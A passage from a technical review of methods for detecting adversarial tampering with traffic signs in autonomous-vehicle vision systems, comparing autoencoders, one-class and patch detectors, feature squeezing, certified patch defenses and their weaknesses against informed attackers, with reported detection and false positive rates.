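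An autoencoder trained only on clean crops detected 93.9% of crops attacked with the strongest noise (ε = 0.1). Its precision was 94.9%, giving an F1 score (the harmonic mean of detection rate and precision) of 94.4%. If the test contained equal numbers of clean and attacked crops, these figures imply a false positive rate of about 5%.

The detector did poorly at low ε, as the ε² rule predicts. But weak noise can still do harm. Under PGD at ε = 0.03, the repair recovered about 30 points, so the classifier must have lost at least about that many. Noise at that strength adds about an eleventh of the squared error that it adds at 0.1. There is probably a range of noise strengths that mislead the classifier but are too weak for the detector to catch.

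To close this gap, Martinović's team built the feature autoencoder, which reconstructs the classifier's feature maps instead of the crop. Its detection rate rose from 72% to 100% as ε increased, but its false positive rate was about 70%. If all these figures come from the same threshold, the 72% rate is barely better than chance, because flagging 70% of crops at random would also catch 70% of the tampered ones. The 100% rate at ε = 0.1 is well above chance, but the image autoencoder already caught 94% of tampered crops at that ε with far fewer false positives.

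The team describes the feature autoencoder as significantly better at detection and accepts the false alarms for the sake of safety. Comparing the two detectors would require their results at the same false positive rate, or their ROC curves, and the team published neither. At the current threshold, a car would have to treat most clean signs as suspect. A higher threshold might make the feature autoencoder useful.

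The weakest noise tested, ε = 0.001, is about a quarter of one brightness level in an 8-bit image if pixel values run from 0 to 1. Saving the attacked crop as an 8-bit image would round nearly every value back to the original. An attacker could therefore deliver noise this faint only by changing values inside the recognition software, after the image had left the camera. The next strength tested, 0.006, is about 1.5 levels and would survive rounding. At ε = 0.001, the detection rate was 72% and the false positive rate was 70%, which is about what one would expect if the noise left the feature maps almost unchanged.

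### Stickers, damage and repaired signs

In *Detection of Physical Adversarial Attacks on Traffic Signs for Autonomous Vehicles*, Villarini, Radoglou-Grammatikis and colleagues (2023) trained an autoencoder on normal signs and tested whether it could detect several kinds of change to a sign's physical appearance. On real datasets, it reached an average accuracy of 84% and an F1 score of 0.82. If half the test signs were altered, these scores would imply a detection rate of roughly 73% and a false positive rate of roughly 5%, though rounding alone could put the false positive rate anywhere between 0 and 11%. So the autoencoder seems to have missed about a quarter of the altered signs, many more than Martinović's image autoencoder missed at ε = 0.1.

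Villarini's team counts natural damage as a kind of attack, along with deliberate tampering. Flagging a naturally damaged sign is therefore a success in its test, but it would be a false alarm for a detector of tampering. The result is evidence that an autoencoder can pick out signs that look wrong, but it provides little evidence about whether the autoencoder can distinguish tampering from natural damage.

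The same team trained another network, a *generative adversarial network* (GAN), to produce a clean version of the sign. In a GAN, a generator makes images while a discriminator tries to distinguish them from real ones, and each improves by competing with the other. When a recognition model processed the cleaned signs instead of the altered ones, its average F1 score rose from 0.41 to 0.641, a substantial gain that still leaves many errors. The cleaned sign is also only an estimate of the original. If the alteration hides the digits, the generator may produce a clean sign with the wrong number, and nothing in the image would indicate the error to the planner.

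Lee, Hong and colleagues (2024), in *SSIM-Based Autoencoder Modeling to Defeat Adversarial Patch Attacks*, got much better repairs by training on patched images instead of only clean ones. They trained an autoencoder and a patch generator against each other. The generator repeatedly adjusted its patch to hide the sign from a detection network, and the autoencoder learned to turn the patched image back into the clean one, with 1 − SSIM as part of its training loss. They pasted all the patches into the images digitally, with random changes in size, noise, brightness and contrast.

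The table gives the results for one of the team's three datasets, which has 158 test images of stop and speed limit signs. The detection network is YOLOv8, a newer relative of YOLOv5. Mean average precision measures how well the network finds objects and names them correctly. The ordinary autoencoder is the team's version of an earlier defense trained on squared error.

| Images | No defense | Ordinary autoencoder | SSIM autoencoder |
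|---|---|---|---|
| Clean | 98.9% | 80.2% | 98.9% |
| Adversarial patch | 26.6% | 63.5% | 91.6% |
| DPatch, another patch method | 39.9% | 67.6% | 91.5% |

SSIM may not explain the whole improvement, because the two autoencoders were also trained differently, and training against the patch generator may have mattered more. Results were less consistent in other tests. With Faster R-CNN, an older detection network, the SSIM autoencoder lowered precision on one set of clean images from 96.1% to 88.6%.

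Lee's autoencoder repairs every image it receives without reporting whether the sign was altered. The difference between its input and output could serve as an anomaly score, but Lee and colleagues did not test this. The autoencoder was also trained on patches made with the same methods as those used to test it, so its success is weak evidence of how it would handle tape, paint or posters.

### Detectors that don't rebuild the image

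*One-class methods* learn a description of normal sign images directly, rather than by reconstructing pixels, and score a new image by its distance from that description.

Ruff, Vandermeulen and colleagues introduced one such method in 2018 and tested it on traffic signs in *Deep One-Class Classification*. Their network φ maps each crop to a point in a space with a few dozen dimensions. Training pulls the points for clean crops toward a fixed center c, and the anomaly score is the squared distance

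s(x) = ‖φ(x) − c‖²

The network can learn to send every image to the center, which makes the training loss zero and the detector useless. To prevent this, Ruff's team fixed the center at the network's average output before this training. They also removed the constant terms from the network's layers, since these would let it give the same output for any input.

The team trained the network on 780 clean crops of German stop signs and tested it on 270 clean crops and 20 with adversarial noise. The noise came from an attack that needs only the classifier's decisions. Over ten training runs, the new method had an average AUROC of 0.803, compared with 0.791 for an autoencoder and between 0.605 and 0.738 for three older methods without neural networks. The results varied by about 0.03 from run to run, so the new method and the autoencoder were effectively tied.

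At an AUROC of 0.8, a clean crop gets a higher anomaly score than a tampered one in a fifth of all pairs, which is much too often for a car. The test was also tiny, since the 270 clean crops, at about 30 pictures per sign, show only about nine physical stop signs. Some of the highest scores went to clean signs photographed from an odd angle and badly cropped in the dataset, and a detection network on the road will sometimes frame signs badly too.

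Newer one-class methods start from a network that has already learned general visual features from millions of photographs. PatchCore passes clean images through this network and stores a sample of the features from small regions of each image. The score of a new image depends on how far the features of its most unusual region are from the nearest stored example. PaDiM instead fits a statistical distribution to the features at each position, which works best when every image has the same layout. EfficientAD, a *student-teacher* method, uses only clean images to train a student network to reproduce the general network's output. The two networks' outputs differ on unfamiliar images, and the size of the difference is the score.

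These methods do very well on photographs of factory products. But on everyday photographs with patches, Liezenga and colleagues got an AUROC of about 0.5 from PatchCore and EfficientAD, no better than guessing, and 0.637 from PaDiM. Their own autoencoder with a local score reached 0.965. They suspect that PatchCore's stored examples couldn't cover such varied scenes. Memory limits had forced them to build the store from only 5% of the training images.

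Cropped sign images are more like photos of factory products than everyday photos, because the signs are centered and GTSRB has only 43 designs. PatchCore or a student-teacher network might therefore do much better on signs than in Liezenga's test. But published tests of these methods on tampered signs are hard to find, even from 2025 and 2026, and the small stop-sign experiment from 2018 remains the closest.

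### When the autoencoder rebuilds the tampering too

Bouman and Heskes (2025), in *Autoencoders for Anomaly Detection are Unreliable*, challenged the central assumption that autoencoders reconstruct anomalies poorly. They proved that some autoencoders can reconstruct an input perfectly no matter how far it is from everything in the training data.

The simplest case is a linear autoencoder. Suppose all normal data lie on the diagonal of a plane, at points such as (1, 1), (2, 2) and (3, 3). The autoencoder can store each point as one number, its position along the diagonal. It will also rebuild (100, 100) perfectly, although that point is far from all the others, but it will rebuild the much closer point (2, 3) incorrectly, because the score measures distance from the diagonal, not from the data.

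The general proof works the same way. After training, a linear autoencoder on centered data rebuilds x as x̂ = xVVᵀ, where the columns of V are perpendicular directions of length 1, so that VᵀV is the identity matrix. Now take any input of the form a = cVᵀ, where c is a list of numbers of any size. Its rebuilt version is

aVVᵀ = cVᵀVVᵀ = cVᵀ = a

The reconstruction error is zero, and c can be large enough to put a as far from the training data as one likes.

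Practical autoencoders use nonlinear steps, but those with the most common type, the rectified linear unit, can behave like linear ones outside their training data. Bouman and Heskes trained one on handwritten 4s, 5s and 7s and searched for inputs that it rebuilt well. They found a shape that was none of these digits but had an error of only 0.014, compared with 8.47 for the best-rebuilt training image. Another autoencoder, trained on 0s and 1s, rebuilt a mixture of the two digits almost perfectly.

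These images came from a deliberate search, so the experiment shows that blind spots exist, but not that a random sticker is likely to land in one. An attacker who knew the detector could run the same kind of search. Blind spots are also hard to rule out beforehand. Whether they occurred depended on the choice of digits and the network's random starting values, and some appeared and disappeared from one round of training to the next. Clean validation crops don't reveal them, because an autoencoder with large blind spots can still reconstruct clean signs very well.

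The digit mixtures suggest a problem for speed limit signs. An autoencoder trained on all sign classes learns to reconstruct a 3 and an 8, and may well reconstruct shapes in between. Black tape that makes a 3 look more like an 8 moves the sign from one normal appearance toward another, so the reconstruction error may barely rise. A cleanly printed sign with a false number is an even clearer case, because it looks entirely normal.

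A separate detector for each class would help with some of these cases. The classifier's label would determine which detector checks the crop, so a stop sign misread as a speed limit would go to a detector trained only on speed limit signs and get a high anomaly score. Separate detectors wouldn't help when tape turns one number into a convincing version of another.

The width of the bottleneck also matters. If z is too long, the autoencoder can copy stickers and noise along with the sign. If it is too short, the autoencoder blurs even clean signs, and the errors from blurring hide those from tampering. In the nanofiber test by Bergmann and colleagues, the AUROC was 0.848 with 50 numbers in z, 0.966 with 500 and 0.962 with 1,000, so the width made little difference between 500 and 1,000. But a developer needs examples of defects to measure this, and the best width for finding a sticker may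 not be the best for finding noise.

### Clean signs that score as abnormal

An autoencoder trained on signs in good condition can also reconstruct a worn sign badly, causing the detector to raise a false alarm. *A VLM-Enhanced Framework for Comprehensive Traffic Sign Condition Assessment* (2026), which concerns road maintenance, lists faded colors, cracked lettering, dents, warped or crooked plates, raindrops and overgrown branches as sign condition problems. Of its 706 images of damaged signs, the researchers photographed only 89, drew 317 from a public dataset and made 300 by adding artificial damage to pictures of signs. Realistic images for testing these false alarms therefore seem scarce.

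*Rethinking Infrastructure Inspection as Image Difference Classification* (2026) offers a better sample, with 970 pairs of pictures from National Highways, the authority for England's main roads. About 40% of the signs have some defect. Inspectors' categories include aged, dirty, deformed and vandalized sign faces, as well as loose signs and leaning posts. Only 20 signs have vandalized faces, while 184 have loose or detached faces. Damaged signs may well be overrepresented in the collection, but vandalism accounts for only a small part of the damage.

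Even a small share of worn signs can raise the false positive rate well above the level the threshold was chosen to give. If the detector flags 5% of signs in good condition and half of all worn ones, and one sign in ten is worn, the false positive rate rises from 5% to 9.5%. Signs from other countries, temporary signs at roadworks and new designs could have the same effect, because the autoencoder wasn't trained on them. GTSRB contains German signs photographed by day, so it can't be used to measure how large that effect would be.

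Developers can partly address this by resetting the threshold for each country, using clean local crops. The autoencoder itself may not need retraining. The one that Liezenga's team trained on everyday photographs still reached an AUROC of 0.941 on pictures of military and civilian vehicles. For that test, the team had only 99 clean images for setting the reference level, so a 95th percentile depends on about five images and could easily be inaccurate.

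Adding worn and dirty signs to the training data would reduce false alarms more directly, but the autoencoder would also learn to reconstruct cracks, rust and peeling paint. Irshad's team found patterns of this kind that mislead a classifier, and a detector trained on worn signs would be more likely to miss them.

The National Highways pictures suggest a way to avoid this trade-off. Each pair shows the same sign undamaged and at a later inspection, so a network can detect changes instead of unusual features. A car with access to earlier pictures of the signs on its route could do the same. It would not need to flag a sign that has been rusty for years, and it could detect a clean, well-printed number that wasn't there last week.

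## Experiments with detectors that look for known marks of tampering

A detector trained only on clean signs treats every departure from normal alike, whether the cause is a sticker or rust. Developers who have some idea of what attackers do can instead train a network on tampered signs, or build a test around a property that tampering usually has. Such detectors are often very accurate on the kinds of tampering they were built for, but much less accurate on others.

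### Making tampered signs for training

The most direct method is a classifier with two classes, clean and tampered. For each crop it gives a number p between 0 and 1, which serves as the anomaly score. Training makes the cross-entropy loss small:

L = −[y · log p + (1 − y) · log(1 − p)]

Here y is 1 for a tampered crop and 0 for a clean one. For a tampered crop, the loss is about 0.1 if p is 0.9 and 2.3 if p is 0.1.

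Developers usually make the tampered crops from clean ones. Adversarial noise only has to be computed and added. A pasted patch takes more work:

x′ = (1 − m) · x + m · T(q)

Here, x is the clean crop, q is the patch, and m is a mask that equals 1 where the patch goes and 0 elsewhere. T makes the patch look as if a camera had photographed it on the sign. It scales the patch to a random size, puts it at a random position on the sign, and tilts it to match the sign's angle. It also adjusts the patch to the lighting in the crop and replaces colors that a printer can't produce, since printing accounted for part of the loss that Biton's team measured. Blur, camera noise and compression come last and apply to the whole crop, because a sharp patch on a blurred sign would be too easy to find.

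*Report on adversarial, context-aware and anomaly detection techniques* (Pikoulis, Mavrokefalidis and Lalos, 2026) gives typical strengths for these effects, taken from GuardAI, a European Union research project on AI in vehicles and drones. At the mildest of five levels, brightness varies by up to 10%, motion blur spreads over 5 to 7 pixels, and JPEG quality is 85 to 90 out of 100. At the harshest level, brightness varies by up to 50%, blur spreads over 15 to 21 pixels, and JPEG quality is 15 to 25. GuardAI applies these effects to whole images. A sign detector would need weaker settings, because a 21-pixel blur would wipe out most of a 50-pixel crop.

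The clean training crops need the same blur, lighting and compression as the patched ones. Otherwise the classifier can reach a low loss by learning to recognize the processing instead of the patch. Even then, it may rely on the crisp outline that pasting leaves. A real sticker also has a crisp outline, but a shadow or a projected pattern may not.

If half the training crops are tampered, p is also much higher than the actual risk on the road, where tampering is rare. Developers therefore have to set the threshold by the false positive rate they can accept, as they do with an autoencoder.

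### Accuracy on unfamiliar patches

Kumar and Agarwal (2026), in *The Unseen Adversaries*, tested how well such a classifier detects patches it wasn't trained on. Comparable experiments on signs are hard to find, and this one used everyday photographs. They pasted ten patch designs onto photographs from two large datasets, ImageNet and COCO, using 2,000 photographs from each dataset for each design. A network already trained on other images turned each photograph into a list of features, and a small classifier learned to separate clean photographs from those with one of the ten designs. They then tested the classifier on new photographs, first with the same design and then with the other nine.

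With the familiar design, the best combination of network and classifier was right 99.3% of the time on COCO and 99.0% on ImageNet, but its type of classifier was among those that lost the most accuracy on unfamiliar designs. A vision transformer with a simple linear classifier performed best on unfamiliar designs, averaging 79.9% on COCO and 76.9% on ImageNet, compared with about 97% on familiar ones.

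Kumar and Agarwal published only accuracy, but both tests used the same clean photographs, so the false positive rate can't have changed and the whole drop in accuracy must come from missed patches. If each test had equal numbers of clean and patched photographs, the detection rate of the vision transformer combination fell from at least 93% to between 54% and 66%.

On COCO, the classifier's average accuracy on unfamiliar patches ranged from 73% to 86%, depending on the patch design used in training. Applying standard distortions to the training photographs made little difference. Camera-like noise in the test photographs lowered accuracy on unfamiliar patches by another 5 or 6 percentage points.

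Kumar and Agarwal did not train on many designs, which would probably have made the drop smaller. On the other hand, all ten designs came from one collection, whose makers had computed them against the same three networks. The designs differ from each other far less than they differ from tape, a shadow or a whole-sign poster.

*Secure Traffic Sign Recognition* (Cao, Yuan and colleagues, 2024) presents SafeSign, a method for repairing signs altered with light. The team tried to make its training examples as varied as possible. They trained a network to generate patterns that make a sign classifier fail, rather than copying known attacks. A grid confined each pattern to between one sixteenth and one half of the sign. To keep the network from settling on a few successful patterns, the team rewarded it equally for fooling the classifier and for making its patterns differ from one another.

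SafeSign then learned to make the altered signs readable again by combining several pictures at a time. Cao's team tested it on four kinds of light attack from earlier research: infrared spots, laser lines, shadows and projected graffiti, with 3,000 generated images of each. It raised the accuracy of three recognition models by an average of 54.8% compared with no defense. This is encouraging evidence that training on varied synthetic tampering can prepare a network for kinds of tampering that the training images didn't imitate.

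SafeSign repairs every sign without flagging any as tampered, so it has no detection rate or false positive rate. In training, it combined random pictures of the same sign type rather than successive views of one sign. A car approaching an altered sign gets several views of the same alteration, which may be less useful for repair than pictures with different alterations.

### Marking the altered pixels

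A segmentation network scores each pixel instead of the whole crop. Training it takes no extra labeling, since the software that pastes the patch already has the mask m. The loss is the same cross-entropy as before, averaged over all pixels. If patches cover 4% of the crop, a network that marks nothing classifies 96% of the pixels correctly, so developers usually give the tampered pixels more weight in the loss. They flag the crop if the number of marked pixels exceeds a threshold.

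These detectors can mark the tampered area of an image, and software can then remove the tampering. Kumar and Agarwal list several methods of this type, including Segment and Complete, which detects and removes patches, and PatchZero, which blanks them out. PatchBlock and Jedi also search an image for patches, and researchers have run both on embedded processors.

GuardAI's version, SaliSAM, needs no training on patches. It finds the areas that most strongly activate the recognition network, on the assumption that a patch has to dominate the network's decision. Segment Anything, a general-purpose network that divides any image into separate shapes, supplies exact outlines for those areas, and SaliSAM paints over them. The table compares SaliSAM with an earlier method, Saliuitl, on photographs with one patch each. "Repaired" is the share of successful attacks that the method undid. "Spoiled"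 is the share of clean photographs on which the method caused an error, and is the closest measure here to a false positive rate.

| Photographs | Saliuitl: repaired | Saliuitl: spoiled | SaliSAM: repaired | SaliSAM: spoiled |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 288 of people | 78.1% | 0% | 85.8% | 1.0% |
| 500 of varied objects | 46.2% | 1.2% | 56.3% | 2.4% |

Neither test included traffic signs. The digits on a speed limit sign should influence the decision most, so SaliSAM might well paint over them.

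In *Targeted Physical Evasion Attacks in the Near-Infrared Domain* (NDSS, 2026), Zimmer, Lachnit and colleagues tested a segmentation-based detector on real signs as a defense against their own attack. The attack casts a pattern of infrared light that people can't see but a camera without an infrared filter records as colored blocks. When the team drove past signs at 10 or 30 km/h, the attack succeeded in 80% to 99% of frames, depending on the attacker's goal and the speed.

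The detector runs Segment Anything on the image and counts the shapes it finds. A sign normally has few shapes and the infrared blocks add many, so the detector flags the sign if the count is above a threshold. It doesn't mark which pixels were altered. The detection and false positive rates in the table are calculated from the team's figures for attacks that still succeeded and clean images that passed.

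| Camera | Clean images | Attacked images | Threshold | Detection rate | False positive rate | F1 score |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Standing still | 54 | 400 | 22 shapes | 98% | 0–2% | 99% |
| In a moving car | 476 | 1,158 | 9 shapes | 75% | 3% | 85% |

The 99% score applies only to a stationary camera a few meters from the sign. From a moving car, the detector missed a quarter of the attacked images, probably because many showed the sign from up to 30 m away, where Segment Anything finds fewer shapes. The 2% false positive rate comes from a single error in 54 clean images, so the true rate could easily be 5%. Zimmer's team also seems to have chosen each threshold using the same images it tested on, which would make all these figures somewhat optimistic. A car would need some rule for raising the threshold from 9 shapes to 22 as the sign gets closer.

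For comparison, the team tested two kinds of smoothing and a classifier trained on attacked images. The attack succeeded 95% of the time without a defense and 62% to 68% of the time with these defenses. These tests used digitally altered GTSRB crops, while the 25% success rate against the detector comes from real video, so the comparison gives only a rough idea of how much better the detector is.

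Counting shapes works well for detecting this attack but poorly for many others. A strip of tape on a digit adds at most one shape, and a clean sign may already have many if it has several lines of text or is partly hidden by branches.

### Comparing outputs before and after simplification

*Feature squeezing* runs the same classifier twice, once on the original crop and once on a simplified copy. Simplifying can mean storing fewer brightness levels or replacing each pixel with the median of its neighbors. A clean sign should get nearly the same class probabilities both times. Adversarial noise depends on fine details, so removing them should change the result. The anomaly score adds up the changes over all classes:

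s(x) = Σ |fₖ(x) − fₖ(x̃)|

Here fₖ is the probability of class k and x̃ is the simplified crop. The score runs from 0, for identical outputs, to 2. In this invented example, all three crops show a 30 km/h sign.

| Crop | Before: 30 / 80 / other | After: 30 / 80 / other | Score |
|---|---|---|---|
| Clean | 0.97 / 0.02 / 0.01 | 0.94 / 0.04 / 0.02 | 0.06 |
| Adversarial noise | 0.05 / 0.92 / 0.03 | 0.70 / 0.25 / 0.05 | 1.34 |
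| Tape that turns the 3 into an 8 | 0.04 / 0.94 / 0.02 | 0.06 / 0.91 / 0.03 | 0.06 |

The method needs no tampered examples for training, and developers can set the threshold on clean images alone. It belongs in this group because it tests for one known property of tampering, sensitivity to simplification, which tape doesn't have.

*Feature Squeezing* (2017) set its detector's threshold to flag at most 5% of clean training images. For handwritten digits, reducing the image to pure black and white was enough to detect at least 97.87% of images with noise spread over them. For color photographs, there were some attacks that none of the simplifications worked well against.

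A follow-up, *Feature Squeezing Mitigates and Detects Carlini/Wagner Adversarial Examples* (2017), tested detection against a stronger attack that searches for very small changes. On handwritten digits, the detection rate was 99.3%, with a false positive rate of 1.7%. On small color photographs, the detection rate was 95.3%, but the false positive rate rose to 20.3%. The researchers attributed this rise to the classifier, which got only 78.3% of a sample of clean photographs right and was so unsure of many that simplifying them changed its output. Sign classifiers reach about 99% accuracy on GTSRB, so this should be less of a problem for signs, at least when they are close and well lit.

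Stickers and projected patterns are harder to detect because they survive simplification of the image. One defense Zimmer's team tried was a median filter of the kind used in feature squeezing. It reduced the infrared attack's success rate from 95% to 62%, so about two-thirds of the successful attacks still produced a wrong label after filtering. The filter may have shifted the probabilities, but comparing the labels before and after would often have missed the attack.

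A more drastic simplification is to cover part of the sign. PatchCleanser, a defense from 2022, places square masks over the image one at a time and runs the classifier on each version. The masks overlap and are larger than the patch, so at least one hides the patch completely and leaves only untampered pixels for the classifier to process.

If all the one-mask versions get the same label, PatchCleanser outputs that label. Otherwise, it adds a second mask, in each possible position, to every version whose label differs from the majority. If one of these versions keeps its label under every second mask, PatchCleanser outputs that label. If none does, it outputs the majority label. When the classifier labels the clean sign correctly under every possible pair of masks, no patch of the assumed size can change the final label. This guarantee is called a certificate. It holds because a version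 with the patch hidden keeps the correct label under every second mask, while a version with a false label loses it when the second mask hides the patch.

Saxena, Verma and colleagues (2026) found in *Certified Defense against Adversarial Patches on Traffic Signs via Mask-Aware Training* that traffic signs are a poor fit for this method. They used 2,000 GTSRB test crops, patches covering 2.4% of the crop, and 36 masks, which gives 666 combinations of one or two masks. A small network had an error rate of about 3% with a mask at the border but 50% to 59% with a mask over the center, where the digits are. The method certified none of the 651 speed limit crops with this network, and only 4.8% of all crops with the larger ResNet-50.

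Saxena's team then trained the networks on masked signs, choosing masks over the central part more often than other masks. With this training, ResNet-50 had certificates for 60.0% of crops. The next table shows its accuracy in a test with digitally pasted patches, which the team had computed to attack the undefended network.

| ResNet-50 | Clean crops | Crops with a patch |
|---|---|---|
| Normal training, no defense | 99.2% | 76.6% |
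| Normal training, PatchCleanser | 96.1% | 74.6% |
| Training on masked signs, PatchCleanser | 93.7% | 85.7% |

The better protection lowers accuracy on clean signs by more than 5 percentage points, a large loss when nearly all signs are clean. PatchCleanser also corrects labels without raising a flag. A developer could flag any sign whose label changes under some mask, but with the normally trained small network this would flag more than half of all clean crops, because one central mask alone causes that many errors. The same result suggests a risk for segmentation methods that blank out what they mark, since removing a patch that lies over the number may leave the sign unreadable.

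### GuardAI's other checks and GTSRB Shield

GuardAI describes two more checks for road vehicles but gives no detection rate or false positive rate for either. One compares the outputs of an object detection network and a segmentation network on the same scene. For each detected object, it tests whether the most common segmentation label inside the box matches the detector's label. According to Pikoulis and colleagues, attacks often reduce this agreement even when each network's accuracy stays fairly high.

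Checking the detection network's output against a segmentation network would probably help little with traffic signs. Segmentation networks for driving usually have a single label for all traffic signs, so a 30 sign misread as an 80 would pass the check. The check also starts from the objects that the detection network has found, so it never examines a sign that an attack has hidden from that network.

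The other check reduces an image to a 64-bit code, for example by shrinking it to 8 by 8 gray pixels and recording which are brighter than average. It then counts how many bits differ from the code of an unaltered reference image. A car rarely has a reference image of the same view. Even if it did, each of the 64 pixels would cover a width of 250 pixels in a frame 2,000 pixels wide, so a distant sign 35 pixels wide would fill only a few percent of one. The check might detect a tampered video stream, but it is unlikely to detect a sticker on a sign.

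GuardAI has also developed C-EDL, a method related to feature squeezing. It runs a classifier on several transformed copies of an image and raises the uncertainty estimate when the results conflict. On handwritten digits with strong PGD noise, C-EDL accepted fewer than 20% of the attacked images, while the standard version of the method accepted more than 60%. GuardAI has not yet reported results for traffic signs.

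*GTSRB Shield* (Patil, Akbar Badusha and colleagues, 2026), published by the engineering society SAE, describes an intrusion detection system for traffic sign images. The system extracts features from GTSRB and trains machine learning models to classify the signs and recognize anomalies that could indicate an intrusion. The abstract names accuracy as the measure but gives no figure, baseline or false positive rate, and it doesn't specify the anomalies. Accuracy alone would be weak evidence that the system detects tampering, because a detector that never flags a sign is 99.9% accurate if one sign in 1,000 has been tampered with.

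### Poisoned training data

Some papers on traffic signs report detecting *data poisoning*, in which an attacker alters the images used to train the network. The car then misreads signs that no one has tampered with.

Hapuarachchi, Dang and Xiong (2025), in *Securing Traffic Sign Recognition Systems in Autonomous Vehicles*, added faint noise to GTSRB training images, using one pattern for each class of sign. The network learned to recognize the patterns instead of the signs, and its accuracy on clean images fell from 99.90% to 10.6%. The attack worked only if practically every training image carried the noise. When 5% of them were left clean, accuracy stayed above 90%.

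The same team trained a small network to tell poisoned images from clean ones, using equal numbers of each. Its accuracy ranged from 99.11% to 99.97%, depending on the strength of the noise. The team didn't report a separate false positive rate, but because half the images were clean, it can't have been more than about 2%. The test images probably carried the same noise patterns as the training images, which would have made the task fairly easy.

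These figures can't be compared with those for tampered signs. A poisoning detector runs before the car is sold, on a large computer with no time limit, and the developer loses one training image to each false alarm. It also looks for patterns that repeat across many images, whereas a stickered sign may be the only one of its kind.

### Known tampering compared with unknown

*Adversarial Example Detection for DNN Models* (2021) directly compared the two families of detectors by testing eight of them on photographs of house numbers. Reading digits from a street photograph is similar to reading traffic signs. Three of the detectors had been trained on attacked images and five had not. The table gives results for FGSM noise with ε equal to 8 and 16 brightness levels out of 255.

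| Detector | Detection rate, ε = 8 | Detection rate, ε = 16 | False positive rate |
|---|---|---|---|
| Trained on attacked images, best of three | 99.0% | 99.9% | 0.5% |
| Trained on attacked images, weakest of three | 46.8% | 44.3% | 9–10% |
| Trained without them, highest detection rate (SFAD) | 81.3% | 88.6% | 11.0% |
| Feature squeezing | 47.5% | 51.9% | 5.1% |
| MagNet, based on autoencoders | 8.6% | 18.8% | 0.5% |

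At a false positive rate of 0.5%, the best detector trained on attacked images caught 99% of the fainter noise, while MagNet, an autoencoder method, caught less than 9%. MagNet would catch more with a lower threshold. Martinović's autoencoder did much better than MagNet, but against stronger noise and with a false positive rate about ten times as high. Training on attacked images does not guarantee good detection, since the weakest of the three detectors trained this way did worse than SFAD at a similar false positive rate.

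FGSM noise is old and simple, so this test favors detectors trained on attacks. Kumar and Agarwal's results suggest that much of these detectors' lead would disappear on unfamiliar tampering. An autoencoder does not favor familiar attacks, but it is weak at detecting small stickers, faint noise and false signs that look normal.

A developer who knows the likely threat, such as infrared light picked up by cameras without a filter, has good reason to use a detector designed for it. For tampering in general, a car could run one detector of each kind and flag a sign if either score is too high. If their false positive rates were 3% and 5%, the pair would wrongly flag between 5% and 8% of clean signs, depending on how often both wrongly flagged the same sign. The second detector would be worth the extra false alarms only if it caught tampering the first one missed. Both might well miss a short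 strip of tape on a digit.

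## Attackers who know the detector, and the limits of detection

In nearly all the tests described so far, the attacker did not account for the detector. Detection rates from these tests are upper estimates, because an attacker who knows the detector can pick whatever it misses from the same kinds of tampering.

Suppose 200 different stickers would each make the classifier misread a sign, and the detector flags 190 of them. If an attacker ignores the detector and picks one of the 200 at random, the detection rate is 95%. If an attacker who knows the detector finds one of the other 10, the detection rate is zero, even though the detector and its threshold haven't changed.

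An attacker who knows about the detector has to fool both it and the classifier. This is harder, since only 10 stickers will work instead of 200, but it is often possible. Meng (2017) explained in *MagNet* that this is because the classifier and its defense together form a new classifier. Nobody knows how to build a classifier that can't be fooled, so there is little reason to expect that the combined one can't be.

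### MagNet and the tests of 2017

MagNet uses autoencoders trained only on clean images. Some flag images with a high reconstruction error, and another rebuilds the remaining images before they reach the classifier. Meng first tested MagNet against attackers who didn't know about the defense. For nine of ten attacks on handwritten digits, the system flagged or correctly classified more than 99% of the images. On small color photographs, the figure ranged from 76% to 100%, depending on the attack.

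Meng also found that an attacker who knew the parameters of the autoencoder that rebuilds the input could reduce accuracy to zero. Choosing at random among eight such autoencoders raised accuracy to 80% in a test that left out the detectors.

Carlini and Wagner (2017), in *MagNet and "Efficient Defenses Against Adversarial Attacks" are Not Robust*, then attacked the whole MagNet system, knowing its design but not its trained parameters. They succeeded with 99% of digits and 100% of color photographs. The changes had to be 37% larger for digits and 50% larger for photographs than without MagNet, but the typical change to a pixel value in the photographs was still about 2 of 255 brightness levels.

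Recent work on detecting AI-generated images suggests that reconstruction error is still easy to manipulate. *Training-Free Reconstruction-Based AI-Generated Image Detectors Are Inherently Vulnerable to Adversarial Examples* (Demchenko, Ricker and Fischer, 2026) studied three detectors that use this error. Imperceptible changes to the images made all three much less accurate, and changes designed against one detector often worked on the others. Those attacks raised the error, whereas someone tampering with a sign would need to keep it low, as in the attack on MagNet.

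Carlini and Wagner (2017) had already tested ten other detection methods in *Adversarial Examples Are Not Easily Detected*. Six were much less effective than their developers believed, even against a strong attack that was not designed to evade them. Attacks designed with knowledge of the detector evaded all ten. The table shows four of the methods. "Extra change" is how much larger the alteration had to be than without the detector.

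| Method | Images | Attacker ignores the method | Informed attacker: extra change |
|---|---|---|---|
| Network trained on attacked images | Digits | 98% detected | 13% |
| Network that reads the classifier's feature maps | Color photographs | 81% detected, 28% false positives | 34% |
| Blurring the image before classification | Digits | 80% corrected | None |
| Repeated runs with random parts of the classifier switched off | Color photographs | 95% detected | About 400% |

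The network that reads feature maps works at the same point as the feature autoencoder from Martinović's team. It had caught 99% of images with noise from simple attacks such as FGSM, but a stronger attack weakened it even without targeting it. Blurring is similar to the simplification step in feature squeezing. The random method held up best, although the changes needed to defeat it were still invisible in the color photographs.

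Keeping the detector secret did little to stop attacks in one test on digits. An attacker who knew the method, but had neither the trained detector nor its training images, still succeeded 98% of the time. Carlini and Wagner recommended that developers test against informed attackers and publish the detection rate at a false positive rate of 1%. Few of the sign detectors described so far have published results for either.

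### Printed tests of patch defenses

The 2017 attacks altered digital images. Tests of printed attacks by informed attackers are rare, and the most thorough recent one used clothes instead of signs. In *A Single Set of Adversarial Clothes Breaks Multiple Defense Methods*, Zhang, Hu and colleagues (2025) printed patterns on shirts and trousers to hide people from a detection network. Two people wore the clothes and turned in a circle in front of a camera.

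The team designed one set of clothes against the undefended network alone, and another against that network and two defended versions together. One defended version used adversarial training, in which the network learns from attacked images. The other used FNC, which limits unusually strong values inside the network. The table gives the attack success rates for both sets.

| Defense | Clothes that ignore the defenses | Clothes designed against two defenses |
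|---|---|---|
| None | 96% | 96% |
| Adversarial training | 5% | 65% |
| FNC | 95% | 98% |
| IDBD, which filters out unusually busy regions | 25% | 70% |
| LGS, which smooths abrupt changes | 28% | 83% |
| Jedi | 79% | 88% |
| Segment and Complete | 96% | 96% |
| NAPGuard, a network trained to find patches | 96% | 96% |

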